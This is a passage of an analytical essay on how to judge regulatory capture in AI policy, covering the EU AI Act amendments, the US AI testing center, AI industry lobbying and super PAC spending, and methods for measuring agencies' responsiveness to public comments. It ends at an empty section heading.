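The stated purpose of the European Union's AI Act can serve as a baseline. According to the European Commission's *Article 1* page, the Act is meant to improve the EU's internal market, promote the uptake of trustworthy AI and support innovation, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the environment. Officials could cite the first three aims to defend a lenient decision, or the aim of protection to defend a strict one. But "while ensuring" reads like a condition on the other aims, so a decision that sped up the use of AI by clearly lowering protection would be hard to defend as faithful to the Act.

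The EU amended the Act in 2026, partly to give companies more time before some of its duties apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) repeats the original purposes and states the aim of making compliance easier "without reducing the level of protection". People can check whether the amendment meets this aim. The Act originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but the amended version only requires them to take measures to support their staff's understanding. If surveys later found that employees knew less about the systems they used, the lawmakers would have failed to meet their stated aim on this point.

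The same law bans systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that foreseeably produce such images because the provider did not take reasonable precautions. A critic who looked only at the training duty would see a shift toward the industry and miss the ban, which suggests the opposite. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records a clear majority of those voting in favour of the amendments, with 423 votes for, 57 against and 174 abstentions. This does not rule out capture, since it is a single vote and a parliament can also be captured.

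Bodies that a government creates by executive decision are harder to judge, because without a statute they have only the mandate that the government of the day gives them, and a new government may lawfully replace it. The main American office for testing AI models started in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). MeriTalk reports that it has since changed its name and mission statement. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to put the office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

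The office has departed from its old mandate but not from its new one, and the old mandate was the policy of a government that voters had just replaced. The laws that govern NIST probably allow either mandate, so a critic cannot cite the authority of Congress against the change. The critic has to argue from public welfare or majority opinion that the old mandate served the public better, which may well be true.

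### Fourteen goals

AI policy experts do not agree on the goals of regulation. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked about these goals in 17 interviews with policy experts, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers counted 14 distinct goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but the next most common goal, beneficial use of AI, came up in only seven. Transparency and community empowerment were mentioned in four interviews each, fairness and innovation in three each, competitiveness in two, and security and privacy in one each.

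The experts' near-agreement on preventing harm is of limited help in judging changes in an office's priorities. An office that shifts its work from preventing discrimination by hiring software to preventing cyberattacks is preventing harm both before and after the change. Whether it has abandoned the public interest depends on how one compares the two harms, and experts and non-experts alike would disagree about that.

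With 14 legitimate goals, almost any change of priorities advances one and sets back another, so its defenders and critics can both cite a legitimate goal. Some of the experts described capture as putting too much weight on certain goals and too little on others. Capture in AI policy may usually happen this way, but any government also favors some goals over others when it sets priorities. Wei and colleagues decline to say which outcomes would count as capture. Most of their interviewees did not think that American AI policy was captured at the time, although many worried about how much influence the industry had.

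Democracy Journal (2015), responding to this kind of objection, argues that difficulty agreeing on the public interest is little more than a part of living in a democracy, and that the public interest is no harder to define for a regulator than for any other public debate. This seems right but incomplete. People should argue about whether an AI office ought to work on fairness or security, but losing that argument is not evidence of capture. An accusation of capture that relies on a disputed goal is likely to convince only people who already share that goal. It is more persuasive if the change in priorities harms several goals at once, or harms the goal its defenders used to justify it.

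### Measuring a shift

Before judging whether a change in an AI institute's priorities was good or bad, one has to establish that they changed. The institute's name is the easiest evidence to check and the least informative. Both Britain and the United States removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025, but a government can rename an office to please its supporters without changing the staff's work, or gut an office without renaming it. The American office has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but one can't tell from the new name whether it tests more models than it used to.

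The center's mandate is better evidence, because staff have to justify their work by it. NIST says on its web page that the center should "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments and help ensure American dominance of international standards. An office for testing models does not obviously need these duties, and American developers would welcome them. But governments of all kinds defend their exporters abroad, so the mandate is only modest evidence of a departure from the public interest.

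Budgets are harder to change for show, but they need to be compared with the work they fund. Roll Call reported that the center had up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and that the committee's bill would allow $20 million a year. On its own, the proposed increase suggests that the government cares more about testing AI, but the center has also taken on a great deal of work. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that its assigned tasks would cost up to $84 million, including computing power and extra staff. FedScoop reports that Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, proposed raising the sum to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know what the center would need. Underfunding can make an office ineffective, which may suit the companies it tests, but here a legislator who wanted to give it more money also had an ordinary reason to wait.

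It also helps to compare the office's budget with the rest of the department's. If the office loses 20 per cent in a year when the whole department loses 18 per cent, the government has cut spending generally and barely changed its view of AI. The same cut would be much stronger evidence of a changed view if the rest of the department had grown.

An office's staffing and publications are evidence of what it does. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The center had still published at least one assessment that summer, of a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A fair comparison would count such reports by subject for a year or two before and after the change, since a small office may stop publishing for a few months because several people have left. The center could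 also be testing as many models as before and giving the results only to officials, which would leave the public less informed but not necessarily less safe.

It also matters who the center answers to and whether anyone uses its findings. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that the center was only peripherally involved when the government restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and when it delayed and then approved an OpenAI model. The center's staff seem to have tested one of the Anthropic models only days before the restriction took it offline. A count of the center's evaluations would include that test even though it may have mattered little.

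For regulators with power over companies, enforcement is probably the most important measure, but the number of fines means little without the number of violations, which is usually unknown. *Regulatory Review, Capture, and Agency Inaction* (Livermore and Revesz, 2013) proposes that the White House office that reviews American regulations also examine outsiders' petitions for new rules. This would partly address the problem because petitions leave a record of what an agency chose not to do.

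Weak enforcement can have causes other than capture. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described how Facebook had enabled racially targeted housing advertisements, and said that technology companies had sometimes broken old rules for about ten years. The interviewee's explanation was that enforcers did not understand what was happening online and lacked the capacity to act. The public was no better protected than it would have been if the enforcers had been captured.

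### Two opposite accusations

People who allege capture in AI policy often disagree about its direction. One group says that the leading developers want rules that will keep out competitors. Wei and colleagues found that most commentators on AI use "regulatory capture" in this sense. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. Getting a licence takes money and time, which a company with thousands of employees and a legal department can spare more easily than a start-up. One interviewee suggested to Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they spend little more while their competitors have to catch up.

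In September 2026 the debate turned to how fast AI should be developed. Several heads of AI companies had publicly supported slowing down, and Anthropic's head had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that the companies could discuss safety. The Associated Press reported on 18 September that chatbot subscribers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over what they called an illegal agreement among competitors.

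Commentators on the left and the right were suspicious of the AI industry's role in regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought it foolish to have no regulation but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, wrote in the conservative *Washington Examiner* that the industry did not need to capture the regulations because the industry was their "father".

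If only the leading AI companies slowed down, their rivals would catch up. The accusation of capture makes sense if the state forces smaller companies to slow down too, or if the leaders use the agreement to stop competing with each other, much as a cartel restricts output. It also depends on what the companies asked for. Permission to exchange safety findings would add little to their profits, but a legal limit on training might add a lot if their existing models stayed on sale.

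The other accusation is that companies want weak rules or none. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried about this, and only three discussed using regulation to affect competition. Some interviewees described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by broadly exempting open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and by raising the computing-power threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. Livermore and Revesz argue that special interests may seek delay, deregulation and weak rules as often as excessive ones, and that an agency's failure to act can hurt the public as much as excessive regulation.

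Two of the three interviewees who discussed competition doubted that developers were trying to keep out rivals. One said that AI companies had not yet made their products commercially successful, which was a fair point in early 2024 but is no longer true of the largest developers. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when the billion-dollar cost of training a model already keeps most companies out. This argument applies more to developers of the largest models than to smaller companies that adapt existing ones. Whether a licensing requirement hurts those smaller companies depends mainly on where the government sets the threshold.

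The two accusations can both be true. Companies want different things, and a single company may support a licence it can easily obtain while fighting a rule that would make it pay for accidents. The accusers have interests too. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies that complain of capture, and an investor in start-ups who calls a licensing plan capture stands to gain if the plan fails. Carpenter and Moss point out that activists may value safety more than the public does, so a campaign group could push a regulator past what most people want without help from the industry.

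### How the baseline changes the verdict

American tobacco regulation shows how the same policy can look like capture or like a cure for it. In the 1990s the FDA tried to regulate tobacco under its existing food and drug law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, presents this as an agency overcoming the industry's influence to protect public health. Wallach objects that the law would seemingly have forced the agency to take tobacco off the market, since nobody could have shown it to be safe, and that every former chief counsel of the agency opposed the attempt. The FDA was correcting an old failure if the baseline is public health, but overstepping its powers if the baseline is the statute. In the 2000s Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, lobbied for FDA regulation, and Wallach finds it easy to believe that the company mainly wanted to hinder new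 competitors. Someone who cares most about competition could therefore call the eventual law entry-barrier capture, although Cuéllar counts it as a success.

The same could happen with a licence for training large AI models. People who think serious accidents are fairly likely, and that a licence would prevent some of them, will see it as correcting a market that ignores the danger. Those who think such accidents are very unlikely will see mostly higher prices and fewer companies, and will suspect the motives of the developers who asked for it. Polls that favour strict rules would support the licence only in general terms. The purposes of the EU's AI Act could support either side, depending on whether the licence protected people enough to justify its effect on innovation.

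If a government promises in an election to repeal a duty to test AI models and then does so, the repeal is consistent with the public interest as measured by majority preference, but it may still be harmful on a welfare calculation. If an agency instead stopped enforcing the duty while it remained law, it would depart from the public interest as defined by statute, whatever the probability of an accident, and would need some other defence, such as a lack of staff.

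Critics can make their claims more credible by choosing the baseline before they know who gained, and by checking whether their conclusion holds under a different one. Some changes would fail on nearly any baseline. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned the possibility of an exemption written for particular companies. If the exempt models were as dangerous as everyone else's, the exemption would be hard to justify by the statute's purpose, a plausible estimate of the risks or the views of most voters. Most changes in AI priorities are less clear-cut, and critics can usually show that a shift took place and whom it helped, but not that it harmed the public.

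## Intent and action by interested parties

Suppose a government drops a plan to make AI developers report accidents, and this saves the largest developer $10 million a year. The saving gives the company a motive to oppose the plan. If its executives set out to defeat the plan, they had intent, and if they then hired lobbyists, met the minister or paid for advertisements against her, they took action. They had an effect only if the government would otherwise have kept the plan, or been appreciably more likely to keep it. People who allege capture often prove one or two of motive, intent, action and effect, and assume the rest.

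Motive is usually obvious from a company's business. For intent and action, investigators can look at several kinds of record:

| Record | What it can show | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Internal emails, memos and plans | What the company wanted and what it believed about the harm | Whether officials acted on the request |
| Files that a court orders a company to disclose | The same, without the company choosing which files to release | Anything unrelated to the lawsuit |
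| Lobbying filings | Spending, topics and the offices that lobbyists contacted | Which side the company took |
| Registers of officials' meetings | Who met whom, when and on what subject | Informal contacts and what people said |
| Campaign-spending reports | Who paid to help or defeat a candidate | Donors who gave through groups that need not name them |

None of these records directly shows an effect, and only the first two say much about intent.

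Intent is also hard to define. Carpenter and Moss require the industry to act knowingly, which, read strictly, means the company must know that the public will lose. Executives seldom write that down, and often they don't believe it. A developer who fights a testing rule may sincerely think the tests are useless. On a looser reading, the company only has to pursue the policy deliberately for its own benefit, and harm is judged separately against the public-interest baseline. The looser reading seems more workable, because under the strict one a company could avoid a finding of capture by believing its own arguments. But proof that a company knew about the harm is still much stronger evidence, since it rules out honest disagreement.

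### A railroad lawyer and the tobacco companies

Richard Olney's 1892 letter about the Interstate Commerce Commission shows what a railroad might want from its regulator. Olney wrote that the Commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision itself was "almost entirely nominal". He predicted that the Commission would come to share the railroads' view and protect them from hasty and hostile legislation. He wrote that the wise course was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it".

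This is excellent evidence of motive, and the last phrase comes close to showing intent. But it is one lawyer's advice to one railroad president, and it does not show what that president decided or what other railroads did. The only specific step Olney recommended was to leave the law alone. He also noted that the courts had limited the Commission's functions, which would explain weak supervision even if the railroads had done nothing. To test his prediction, a historian would have to compare the Commission's later decisions with what the railroads had requested and what the law required.

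The evidence against the American tobacco companies was far better. Lawsuits by US states in the 1990s forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal files. In one 1969 memo, an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), federal judge Gladys Kessler drew on such files when she ruled that the major companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. The companies could not plausibly claim that they honestly disagreed about the science, because their own staff had told them that smoking was harmful.

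Some of the files concern regulation directly. Early in 1993, the US Environmental Protection Agency published a report concluding that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer in non-smokers. A senior Philip Morris executive soon wrote to the company's chief executive that their overriding objective was to discredit the report, and that they also wanted to prevent states, cities and businesses from banning smoking. The company then helped to set up a group that campaigned for "sound science" in public policy. This proves both intent and action, yet many states and cities banned smoking in workplaces and restaurants over the next two decades. The company may have delayed those bans, but the memo is not evidence of how long.

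Nobody outside the AI companies has yet had that much access to their internal files. The antitrust suit that chatbot subscribers brought in September 2026 could reveal some internal documents if it gets far enough, though they would mainly concern the alleged agreement to slow down. Public statements are a poor substitute for such documents, since Wei and colleagues report that many companies that supported regulation of general-purpose AI in public were much less supportive in private.

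### What AI companies spend on lobbying

Action is better documented than intent in the public record, because American law requires companies and lobbying firms to report their federal lobbying every quarter. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington, reviewed these reports in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. It found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip company Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 22 per cent more than in the second quarter and nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

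Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, more than any other big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). This was up slightly from $5.8 million a year before (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025). Newer companies spent much less, but Anthropic's $1.6 million and OpenAI's $1 million in the first quarter of 2026 were records for both (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026).

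These figures are less exact than they look. Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, lists second-quarter spending of $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI, or about $4.4 million in all. But POGO's growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the same three companies in the same quarter. The two groups must have counted differently. One may have counted some money twice, because a company's own report normally includes what it pays outside lobbying firms, and those firms also report that income. Both groups may still be right that spending is rising, but their figures should not be compared with each other.

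It is also hard to say how much of the money concerns AI. Axios pointed out that the largest companies also lobby about taxes, trade, privacy and online safety. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts lobbying firms' earnings from AI-related work at almost $130 million for 2025. Filings list topics without dividing the fee among them, so that total probably includes a good deal of money for work on other subjects.

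The filings show even less about what the companies asked for. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues, and its lobbyists met members of both houses of Congress and White House officials, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). A company might lobby on safety standards to make them stricter, weaker or closer to what it already does. POGO notes that some AI companies favour more oversight. Campaign-spending reports from 2026 contradict Brendan Steinhauser, the head of an AI safety group, whom POGO quotes as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

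### Two networks of political committees

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 congressional elections. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its biggest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and gave $25 million each, as well as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

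Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised over $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports a $20 million gift from Anthropic to Public First Action, a nonprofit with ties to three super PACs. Campaign Legal Center, which wants limits on political spending, puts the total from AI developers, executives and investors at more than $180 million in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That total includes gifts to groups that do not disclose their donors.

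These donors have been fairly open about their intent. Wei and colleagues cite a 2023 announcement in which Andreessen Horowitz promised to support like-minded candidates and oppose those who would "kill America's advanced technological future". One of their interviewees said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. The announcement shows that the firm meant to change policy, but not that it expected the change to harm the public. The same is true of Anthropic's gift, which may reflect concern about safety, a hope that stricter rules will burden its rivals, or both.

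Interested parties outside industry, such as unions, can also offer politicians resources other than money, and Carpenter and Moss list votes, volunteers and information among these. Critics have made similar accusations against philanthropic funders who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. A foundation can want a policy that most people would reject even if it has no profit at stake, and its grants and meetings are actions just as a company's lobbying is. An accuser would need the same evidence of intent and effect as for a company.

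The most expensive fight was in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores sought the Democratic nomination for a safe seat in June 2026. Bores, a state legislator, had sponsored the RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) gives a higher figure, nearly $19 million, for three AI-focused committees combined. Bores finished a close second, although the side supporting him spent roughly twice as much as the side opposing him.

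Bores's loss does not show that the $8 million spent against him worked. He might have lost without it, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The money could not have affected the RAISE Act, which the governor had signed the previous December. It could make other legislators hesitate to sponsor such a law, but Bores argued that the race had brought AI to the forefront of politics, which might encourage them instead.

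Leading the Future had a clearer failure in November. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. This was the most the AI industry spent on any competitive race in the general election. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

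Earlier in the year the same committees had looked very successful. An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, and only one had lost. But committees can choose candidates who are likely to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side supported by AI and crypto super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had results by the morning after the November election.

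Those losses do not prove the money was useless, either. Democrats won control of Congress in November partly because of anger over data centers (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). A Republican who lost by five points might have lost by eight without the advertisements. Money can also influence lawmakers through fear. White thinks much of the crypto committees' power in Congress came from lawmakers' belief that the committees were dominant, and that belief can change lawmakers' votes even if a committee loses a race or never enters one.

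### Counting the channels of influence

When Wei and colleagues studied the industry's influence, hardly any of this election money had arrived. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, because most information about influence is not public. The experts they interviewed were mostly American, with a few from Britain and the EU. In each interview, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes, the interviewer showed the experts a table of possible channels of influence, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

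Agenda-setting, which means steering which problems and solutions officials discuss, came up in fifteen interviews. Advocacy, such as lobbying, private meetings and dinners, came up in thirteen, influence over academic research in ten, and the selective release or withholding of information in nine. Influence over the media came up in seven, as did officials' deference to people with technical or social status. Only four experts thought donations and gifts were important at the time, although another expected them to become so. The same experts would probably consider donations more important after the 2026 elections.

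Most of the experts did not think American policy was captured yet, which is unsurprising because the United States, Britain and the EU were not enforcing any rules made specifically for general-purpose AI. There was little regulation to capture, although anyone seeking to capture policy could still try to prevent regulation. The counts therefore show which channels informed people were worried about early on, not how often companies used each channel or whether it worked. The table may also have reminded some experts of channels they would not have mentioned unprompted.

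In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for influence in news reports. They listed 27 "mechanisms of capture" in five categories. These include familiar kinds of pressure, such as lobbying, political contributions and private meetings, but also hyping technology, disregarding existing laws and sponsoring events. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

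The researchers chose 25 of the articles at random from 100 that experts had shared in a private discussion forum. They found the other 75 by searching Google News for reports on AI policy from around three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, each of which included an international AI summit. The search returned 24,629 results. They kept only articles from Reuters, because an earlier analysis had rated it the most reliable source, and narrowed these to 683 by searching the titles for certain words. They judged 181 of those relevant and credible, and sampled 75 across the three periods.

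Two researchers read each article separately and noted which mechanisms they saw. They initially chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, partly overlapped on 44 and had no mechanisms in common on 35. They discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. Some disagreement was inevitable with 27 mechanisms to choose from, but the 35 complete mismatches suggest that other researchers might arrive at quite different totals.

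The choice of articles mattered even more. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the experts' forum but in only 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. For officials moving to or from industry, the figures were 24 and 5 per cent. The experts had collected articles that dealt with capture, so their higher percentages are not surprising. The lobbying percentages do not measure how much lobbying took place.

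Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs" and cannot show whether the mechanisms affected regulation. Their appeal to policymakers to treat the industry's power as an emergency therefore needs other evidence. If Reuters reports that a company lobbied against a rule, they count the article the same way whether the rule failed, passed unchanged or never had a chance of passing. If a company quietly persuades an official, they count it only if a journalist reports it.

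Some of the 27 mechanisms are not attempts to influence regulation. A company that ignores a privacy law may just be breaking it, which is evidence of capture only if the company has persuaded the authorities to allow it. Another mechanism, a government's adoption of the industry's framing, describes what officials do, and they may have reached the same view on their own. The list is most useful as a guide to where an investigator might look.

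### Would the policy have changed anyway?

To show an effect, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the effort, which nobody can observe. Let $p_1$ be the probability that a government drops a rule when companies campaign against it, and $p_0$ the probability that it drops the rule when they do not. If campaigning never backfires, the share of the companies' victories that they actually owe to their campaigns is

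$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

In an invented example, governments drop 60 per cent of such rules without a campaign and 80 per cent with one. The campaigns are effective, but they account for only a quarter of the rules dropped after a campaign ($0.2 / 0.8$). If governments dropped only 20 per cent without a campaign, the share would be three quarters. The same lobbying is therefore stronger evidence of capture under a government that wanted to regulate than under one that already opposed regulation. Carpenter and Moss do not say how large an "appreciable part" has to be.

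Campaign Legal Center describes influence over policy in the second Trump administration as a return on the AI industry's donations. Trump had campaigned on repealing President Biden's order on AI, so he would probably have repealed it without the donations. A decision that he had not promised and that donors had specifically asked for would be stronger evidence of their influence.

Timing can help show whether a company caused a policy change. If officials had already drafted the change before the company first asked for it, the company probably did not cause it. If officials had defended a rule for months and dropped it a week after meeting the company, with no new evidence or change of minister in between, the meeting is a plausible cause. Dated drafts and meeting registers are therefore more useful together.

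But companies also lobby because they expect a change in policy. POGO reports that members of Congress had introduced at least 99 bills on AI by October 2026, and that lobbying rose as the prospect of regulation grew. Here the threat of rules caused the lobbying, but an observer who saw the two rise together could easily conclude the reverse. An observer who relies on timing will also miss influence through threats. Carpenter and Moss mention theories in which a regulator wants to serve the public but backs down for fear of political or legal retaliation. An official who drops a rule for this reason may do so before any lobbyist contacts them.

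Rejected requests are often as informative as successful ones. Suppose a developer asks for five changes to a draft law, and the government accepts only the two that consumer groups and independent engineers also wanted. The developer probably made little difference. If the government instead rejects the popular changes and accepts a narrow exemption that nobody else requested, the result is hard to explain without the developer's influence. Investigators need the original requests to tell these cases apart, though companies sometimes ask for more than they want so that they can appear to compromise.

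Comparing jurisdictions is the closest that most researchers can get to an experiment. Imagine that the share of AI accident-reporting bills that pass falls from 40 to 20 per cent in states where companies start campaigning against them, and from 40 to 30 per cent in similar states where they do not. Something other than the campaigns, perhaps a change in national politics, presumably caused a fall of 10 points everywhere. The campaigns would then account for the other 10 points:

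$$(40 - 20) - (40 - 30) = 10$$

Comparing states with and without company campaigns works only if AI legislation in both groups would have developed the same way without the campaigns. Companies choose where to spend, so the comparison may understate the campaigns' effect if they concentrate on states where a bill is likely to pass, and overstate it if they prefer states where opposition to the bill is already growing. Stigler's comparison of truck limits had a similar weakness, since the states differed in more than the strength of their railroads. States also copy one another, so a campaign in California may affect a bill in Illinois. Still, fifty state legislatures can each write AI rules, which gives researchers far more to compare than a single decision in Congress would. Researchers would lose much of that advantage if Leading the Future got the national rulebook it wants.

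## One-directional responsiveness

Responsiveness is how often, and in which direction, a policy changes after a group asks for a change. An observer can assess it by comparing a draft rule with the final text and checking the comments sent in between to see who asked for what. If officials keep granting one side's requests and refusing the other's, they may be favouring the first. A lobbying report shows only that a company tried to influence a rule, while this comparison also shows what officials did next.

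### Counting requests and changes

A researcher first lists every change that each group requested, counting requests rather than letters because one letter may contain dozens. The researcher then codes each request as weakening the rule (an exemption, a later deadline or a looser limit) or strengthening it (a new duty or a tighter limit). Finally, the researcher compares the draft with the final text, marks each request as granted or refused, and divides the number granted by the number made.

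Suppose an agency receives 60 requests for weaker rules and grants 31 of them, and receives 40 requests for stronger rules and grants 9. The success rates are

$$\frac{31}{60} \approx 52\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{9}{40} = 22.5\%$$

so people who wanted weaker rules succeeded more than twice as often. One could also say that 31 of the agency's 40 changes, or 77.5 per cent, weakened the rule. But that figure depends heavily on who wrote in. If 80 per cent of requests were for weaker rules, an agency that granted exactly half of each side's requests would still make 80 per cent of its changes in that direction. To see whether it treated the two sides differently, one needs the success rates.

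Even a gap in success rates may have an innocent explanation. Here are the same 100 requests, split by whether they came with data:

| Request | Granted, with data | Granted, without data | Granted in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker rules | 30 of 50 (60%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 31 of 60 (52%) |
| Stronger rules | 6 of 10 (60%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |

The agency granted 60 per cent of requests that came with data and 10 per cent of those that did not, whichever side made them. One side had a higher overall approval rate only because it supplied data with five-sixths of its requests, while the other did so with a quarter.

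Officials have good reasons to prefer requests that come with data, since an American court may strike down a rule that lacks evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in which respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2019) cites research suggesting that officials pay more attention to the technical arguments that large businesses often make than to the moral and personal ones that citizens tend to make.

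But a preference for data can let an industry control a rule even if no official is biased. A factory can measure what comes out of its own chimney, while its neighbours usually cannot. An AI developer has test results and usage records for its models, while a group worried about those models may have only what the developer chose to publish. The developer can also submit the results that help its case and withhold the rest. A researcher who wants to know whether officials are biased should therefore compare requests that came with similar data. The same comparison hides whether the industry gets its way because of its resources, since the data are one of those resources. The agency in the example could learn more by checking the industry's figures or paying for its own measurements. It is uncertain whether AI companies use this advantage in public comments, since Tran and colleagues found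 that businesses cited less outside evidence than most other groups.

### What studies of American rules found

*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters had an important influence on the content of the final rules, while other commenters did not. The influence of business also grew as its share of the comments increased. Earlier studies of public comments had found little sign that business had disproportionate influence.

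In related work on 40 rules from four agencies, Susan Yackee had coders read almost 1,500 comments along with the draft and final texts. The rules tended to change in the direction commenters wanted, and many specific recommendations from interest groups appeared in the final text. She also found that agencies responded less to these groups when Congress had given clear instructions. If that holds for AI, an office that works without a statute may be especially easy for interest groups to influence.

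Influence over a rule may fall well short of capture. *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking* (2014), Yackee's chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book, defines capture as control of an agency's decisions by an outside group, and treats influence as necessary but not sufficient. Yackee applied this distinction to 36 US Department of Transportation rules, covering both the period before the draft and the comment period. Businesses took part at a high rate and seemed to influence some rules, but they did not dominate. She suggests that state and local governments may have helped to prevent capture by giving officials another source of information.

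This standard is demanding and probably sensible. An industry that wins 52 per cent of its requests has influence, but one would expect an industry in control to win nearly all the requests it cared about, including those that other groups fought. However, as Wallach objected, the standard leaves out the public interest. An industry could control a decision and still be right about it, or use modest influence to remove the one provision that mattered.

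Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) gives a reason to compare the texts themselves rather than rely on an agency's account of them. When an American agency issues a final rule, it publishes an explanation that cites many of the comments it received. Love analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of these citations came without any change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. According to Tran and colleagues, Love concludes that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court, while keeping their own policy.

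A researcher who measured influence by counting citations would therefore overestimate it, perhaps most for the groups with the best lawyers. Love's finding makes capture through public comments look less common than it would from citation counts alone, but does not rule it out, because a commenter may want the text to stay as it is. If a company asks an agency to keep an exemption that a consumer group wants removed, and the agency keeps it, the company has got what it wanted even though the text did not change. The list of requests should include requests to keep the text unchanged.

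The opposite mistake is to credit a commenter with one of the many changes that officials would have made anyway. Andrew Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, argues that researchers should compare individual instructions, such as a duty to keep a record, instead of whole documents. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, did this for 29 EPA rulemakings. They extracted 12,243 proposed obligations, used a language model to match comments to them, and checked what became of each obligation in the final rule.

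The EPA revised 69 per cent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, but also 51.5 per cent of the rest. Most of its revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned. Fan and Yao could not establish that comments made a revision more likely within a single rulemaking. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also made no clear difference. The EPA revised 62.3 per cent of obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3 per cent of those with at least one supporter.

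These results are less at odds with the Yackees' than they seem. Fan and Yao measured whether the text changed, not whether the rule became weaker, and some revisions only tidied the wording. Their text-comparison software often could not tell such edits from substantive changes. But if officials rewrite half of a draft regardless of complaints, a change to a clause that a company complained about is weak evidence that the complaint caused the change.

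### Before and after the comment period

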